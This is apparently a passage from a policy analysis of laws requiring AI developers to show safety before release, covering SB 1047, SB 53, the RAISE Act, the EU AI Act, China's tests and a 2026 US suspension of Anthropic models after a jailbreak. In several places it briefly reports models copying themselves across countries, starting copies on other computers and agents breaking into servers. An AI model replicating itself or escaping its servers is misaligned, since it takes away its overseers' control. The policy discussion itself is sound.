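The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still prohibited a developer from releasing a model, or using it internally, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The first statement could be filed up to 30 days after release, and nobody outside the company had to approve anything beforehand. An independent auditor would check each year whether the developer had met its duties.

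The signed statement had to assess the risk that the developer's protocol would fail to prevent a critical harm even if everyone followed it. This requirement is worth copying because a company cannot meet it by listing procedures.

The final bill would have given only partial protection against the three behaviours. It treated help with a biological weapon as a critical harm if it led to mass casualties, but not if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the same information elsewhere. Calvin explains that this exception would not cover a model that combined obscure virology papers into usable instructions. This is a sensible way to define "help", because the baseline is what an ordinary person can find rather than everything that has been published.

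Break-ins counted as critical harms only if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and self-replication did not count. Developers would have had to report the escape of a model's weights within 72 hours, but only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The prohibition on unreasonable risk exempted work that was exclusively training or reasonable evaluation, and most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened during training or evaluation. Developers would have had to secure their computers before training began, but not to show that a test was safe to run.

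### The veto

Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model in a high-risk setting. He did not object that the standard of proof was too high, and he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

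Later evidence supports part of Newsom's argument. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four countries in Palisade Research's experiment, runs on a single graphics processor, so a model's size is a poor guide to whether it can replicate. But his alternative, rules based on "empirical evidence and science", requires someone to produce the evidence, and SB 1047 would have made developers do so. Keeping the bill's duties and adding a cheap screening test for smaller models would have been a better response to his objection.

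### What the laws now require

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, a year after the veto. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. They must not make materially false statements about those risks. The act does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model.

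In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, no longer contains the prohibition and closely follows California's law.

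The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *From Principles to Rules*). A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail. Companies that sign it must consider weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and may proceed only if they judge the remaining risks acceptable under criteria they set themselves.

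| Law | What the developer must show | To whom | Standard | When | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Its risk framework and a summary of each new model's assessment | The public | Follow its own framework and make no materially false statements | By release | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same | The public and a state office | Much the same | By release | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
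| AI Act and code (EU) | Evaluations, and that systemic risks are acceptable | The AI Office | Criteria that the developer sets under the code | By release, with later updates | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws requires a guarantee. A developer could comply with the two American acts by publishing a framework that promised little and following it. The European code comes closer, because its signatories have to conclude that the risk is acceptable before they go ahead, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. But signatories do not need the Commission's agreement before releasing a model, and the code sets no maximum failure rate.

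### China's tests of forbidden content

China already requires evidence before release that some AI services will not produce certain content, though its rules concern speech rather than weapons. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, many of them political, and explains how to test for them. Providers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a separate sample of at least 300 questions that it should not answer.

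These rules show that a government can require developers to test for forbidden outputs before release, and that developers will comply. Developers could comply because the authorities chose a standard that tests can confirm. A service could answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass. That 5% failure rate may be tolerable for political speech, when censors can also punish users and delete posts, but it is far too high for requests about engineered viruses. The Chinese rules are therefore better evidence that a government can require testing than that it can achieve the level of safety Russell and the other scientists want.

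### Claude Fable 5 and approval without a standard

In June 2026, the US government stopped the sale of a model without a law written for that purpose. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

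CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. In its statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The concern was that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. The government first let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, then lifted all the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary,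 Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither the government nor Anthropic explained what had changed technically.

For 18 days, Anthropic needed a government's approval to sell a model, but outsiders did not know what it had to show to get it. If one jailbreak is enough to stop a sale, every leading product could be blocked, since the UK AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in all the systems it tested. If only some jailbreaks are serious enough, developers need to know which. OpenAI agreed to a similar request to limit its release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

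Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the department based the controls on a 2018 law about exports of emerging technologies. The department treated giving a foreigner access to a model as an export, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that lawyers still debate whether existing law supports this. Even if it does, export law is a poor way to guarantee safety. An American citizen can misuse a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner can, and restricting access by nationality doesn't stop an agent from breaking into a server on its own.

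The episode showed that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn within hours, which it could not have done if the model's weights had been public.

### How approval before release could work

Under pre-deployment approval, a developer may not release a system until an authority accepts the evidence that it is safe. The United States has required this for drugs since a disaster in 1937. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts how a company checked a liquid medicine's flavour, appearance and smell, then sold it even though it contained a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died. In 1938, Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject one. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness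 as well as safety.

The length of a regulator's deadline would matter just as much for AI. The laboratory trial of novices in Cambridge ran for about eight weeks, and the researchers took almost six more months to publish. A regulator with 60 days could not commission such a trial and read the results, so it would have to rely on whatever the developer sent. It might have time with 180 days, but developers now replace their leading models faster than that.

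*Certified Safe* proposes a process based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. The developer first asks a regulator for permission to train a model using more than some amount of computing power, and describes its security measures and how capable it expects the model to become. During training, the developer and the regulator agree on a list of requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer carries out the experiments, and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document stating where and how the developer may deploy it.

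Agreeing on the experiments before anyone knows the results is the plan's greatest strength. It removes the temptation to choose a convenient test or definition afterwards, and it lets the reviewer see which result would have stopped the release. Starting before training also addresses the danger that an agent escapes during development.

The plan depends on experiments that do not exist yet. *Certified Safe* lists this among its main challenges. The others are that it is hard to list every requirement, that developers could secretly use an unapproved model inside the company, and that computing power is a poor way to decide which models need approval. Engineers know how to test wings, so an aircraft regulator can require one that survives a stated load. But if a regulator required that an AI model be unable to help a novice make a bioweapon, it would have to accept as evidence either a trial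 of hundreds of people or a safety case with several uncertain estimates.

### The parts of a workable requirement

A law that demanded a guarantee would have to cover at least the following points. Each would create work for both sides.

| Part of the law | What the developer would do | What the regulator would do |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Apply them to one named version of a product | Define a copy, a break-in and help, and rule on unclear cases |
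| Risk target | Show how much of the target its evidence supports | Choose the number, and state whether it applies to each system or all together |
| Accountable signatory | Have a senior officer sign the claim and describe how he or she checked it | Investigate false statements |
| Outside evaluation | Provide a version without safeguards, full records and failed tests | Choose the evaluators and keep them independent of the developer's money |
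| Expert regulator | Pay fees and answer questions on time | Employ people able to find the flaws in a safety case |
| Updates | Record every change and repeat the affected tests | Define which changes are small enough to skip a full review |
| Public weights | Test the model after trying to remove its safeguards | Decide before release, since nobody can recall the weights |
| Monitoring | Watch for violations and keep records that staff cannot alter | Inspect those records without warning |
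| Incident reports | Report violations and blocked attempts within days | Warn other developers and review the approval |
| Withdrawal | Practise shutting down every copy it controls | Order a suspension on published grounds, with a right of appeal |

The definitions and the risk target depend on political choices. SB 1047 avoided setting a target by prohibiting "unreasonable" risk and leaving courts to decide what that meant. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its safety protocol with those of similar companies, so a careless developer could look reasonable if the others were careless too. A numerical limit fixed in advance would not change with industry practice, but legislators would have to defend it in public.

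A law would need to be especially careful in how it sets out the rules for outside evaluation. Under SB 1047's final text, auditors would have checked whether a company had carried out its duties, which is easier than checking whether its model was dangerous. To test a guarantee, evaluators would need to try to break the product's safeguards and look for flaws in the developer's argument that it is safe. They would also need the right to publish their main conclusion. When METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring in 2026, OpenAI was allowed to remove sensitive information from the public summary. Having a regulator appoint the evaluators and receive the full report would avoid most of the problems caused by company control over what is disclosed.

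Yearly checks are too infrequent to keep up with model updates. Claude Opus 4.5 usually failed to start a working copy of a model on another computer, but three months later Opus 4.6 usually succeeded. A law could require a short set of tests for every new version and a full review when the results change by more than an agreed amount. Developers would then have an incentive to understate changes, so the regulator should run some of the short tests itself.

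Withdrawing a released model was also a problem in drafting SB 1047. According to Brookings, a June amendment left it unclear whether developers needed a kill switch for models they had published and no longer controlled. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the rule would end open-source AI. The final text explicitly limited the duty to models the developer controlled. Developers could follow that rule, but it left no way to stop the other copies. According to 2024 figures from Brookings, people can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A regulator therefore has to judge an open model before release by what it can do without its safeguards.

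### If nobody can comply

The most serious objection to requiring a guarantee is that nobody could give one, so the law would amount to a ban. The evidence partly supports this. No developer can show by testing that a leading model has less than a one in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and no one has proved mathematically that a language model will not help with a weapon. *AI governance through global red lines* concedes that the developers of many current models probably cannot prove compliance.

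Russell accepts that consequence. He says the operator of a nuclear plant or the maker of an aircraft is not excused for not knowing how to make it safe, and he sees no reason to treat AI companies differently. He also compares the way they build AI to breeding ever larger birds to carry passengers. A breeder could select the calmest birds for generations without learning why one stays calm or what it would do in a storm. The breeder could show a regulator records of past flights, but no design. The solution would be to build an aeroplane instead, and Russell thinks a strict rule would push AI companies to look for the equivalent.

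The comparison shows why a good record is not enough, but it assumes that an equivalent of the aeroplane can be built. Nobody has yet designed a system that is as useful as a large language model and whose behaviour engineers can prove. Aviation is also a less helpful precedent than Russell suggests, because its regulators accepted evidence of good practice when they could not confirm that flight software met their target. An AI company could fairly ask for the same treatment, although aviation software had a written specification and far simpler tasks.

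Whether a developer could meet the demand depends on the product and the danger. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers could support a strong claim about copying them if it had a verified cap on outgoing data. A company whose agents can reach only a verified list of computers could support a similar claim about direct break-ins. Neither could give a comparable guarantee about biological weapons for a general model that knows a lot of biology. A strict law would therefore ban some products, such as an open model with expert knowledge of viruses, and restrict others. An office assistant might pass if it ran on a closed network.

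Whether a strict rule is worth it depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree about that. Legislators who choose such a rule should at least admit that it would take some current products off the market. Calling it a testing requirement would invite the accusation of dishonesty that opponents wrongly made against SB 1047.

### Large firms, foreign firms and paperwork

Requiring proof would favour large companies, because start-ups and universities cannot pay for the trials. Ruling out an uplift of five percentage points, even for a harmless system, would take a trial with 470 people working in laboratories for weeks. SB 1047 dealt with this by exempting models that cost less than $100 million to train, which led Newsom to complain about small but dangerous models. A cheap initial test, followed by a full review of only the worrying models, would address both the expense and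 Newsom's complaint better than a limit on cost. A government could also pay for trials and let several developers use the results.

A national law can stop companies from selling a model to the country's residents, but residents could still download one published abroad. During the Fable 5 suspension, critics complained that the government was giving Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, a national rule on closed models would delay attackers by only about that long. The rule would be more effective against failures by a developer's own agents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, because those depend on how the company runs its systems.

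Schuett and colleagues write that detailed rules are easy to enforce but become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes. The Nimrod's safety case became a box-ticking exercise of this kind. Broad principles, such as "the system must be safe", adapt better but leave companies unsure of what to do and cost more to enforce. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles and close supervision, then adding rules as the science improves.

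That advice suits an immature field, but it assumes a regulator with good staff and access to information, and its proponents admit that both are limited. A new agency with a vague standard and few experts would probably approve whatever the companies wrote. It would be safer to start with a few firm rules that need little judgement, such as requiring companies to report every blocked attempt by a system to copy itself, and to add powers as the agency learns to use them.

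### If-then rules as a middle course

If-then commitments allow action before anyone can give a full guarantee. They require a developer to hold back a model above a danger threshold until the required protections are ready. Models below the threshold can be sold after light testing, so the rule does not ban weak or harmless systems. The first version of SB 1047 worked in much the same way, since it exempted developers from most of the later duties if they could rule out a hazardous capability.

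Such a law might use the weapons claim set out earlier. If a developer could not show that its unprotected model raises novices' success by less than five percentage points, its safeguards would have to withstand attacks by ten specialists for three months. If the specialists got through, the developer would have to repair the safeguards and repeat the test before release. The law would demand evidence that developers can already produce, and the legislature could raise the requirement as methods improve.

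Companies write their own conditions and can change them, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for self-replication. A law could correct this weakness by setting a threshold that only a regulator could change, and the regulator would have to give reasons that others could challenge. The regulator would also have to decide whether a model had reached the threshold, because a developer with a product to sell has a strong incentive to conclude that it has not.

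An if-then rule still gives less than Russell wants. It allows the release of a model whose safeguards survive three months of attack, though they may fail in the fourth. It also relies on testers noticing the dangerous ability in time. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it if somebody detects the failure early. An open model's protections have to be in the weights, and existing protections of that kind are either easy to remove or have been tested only on small models. An if-then law applied honestly would therefore stop the release of open models above the threshold until someone finds a protection that lasts.
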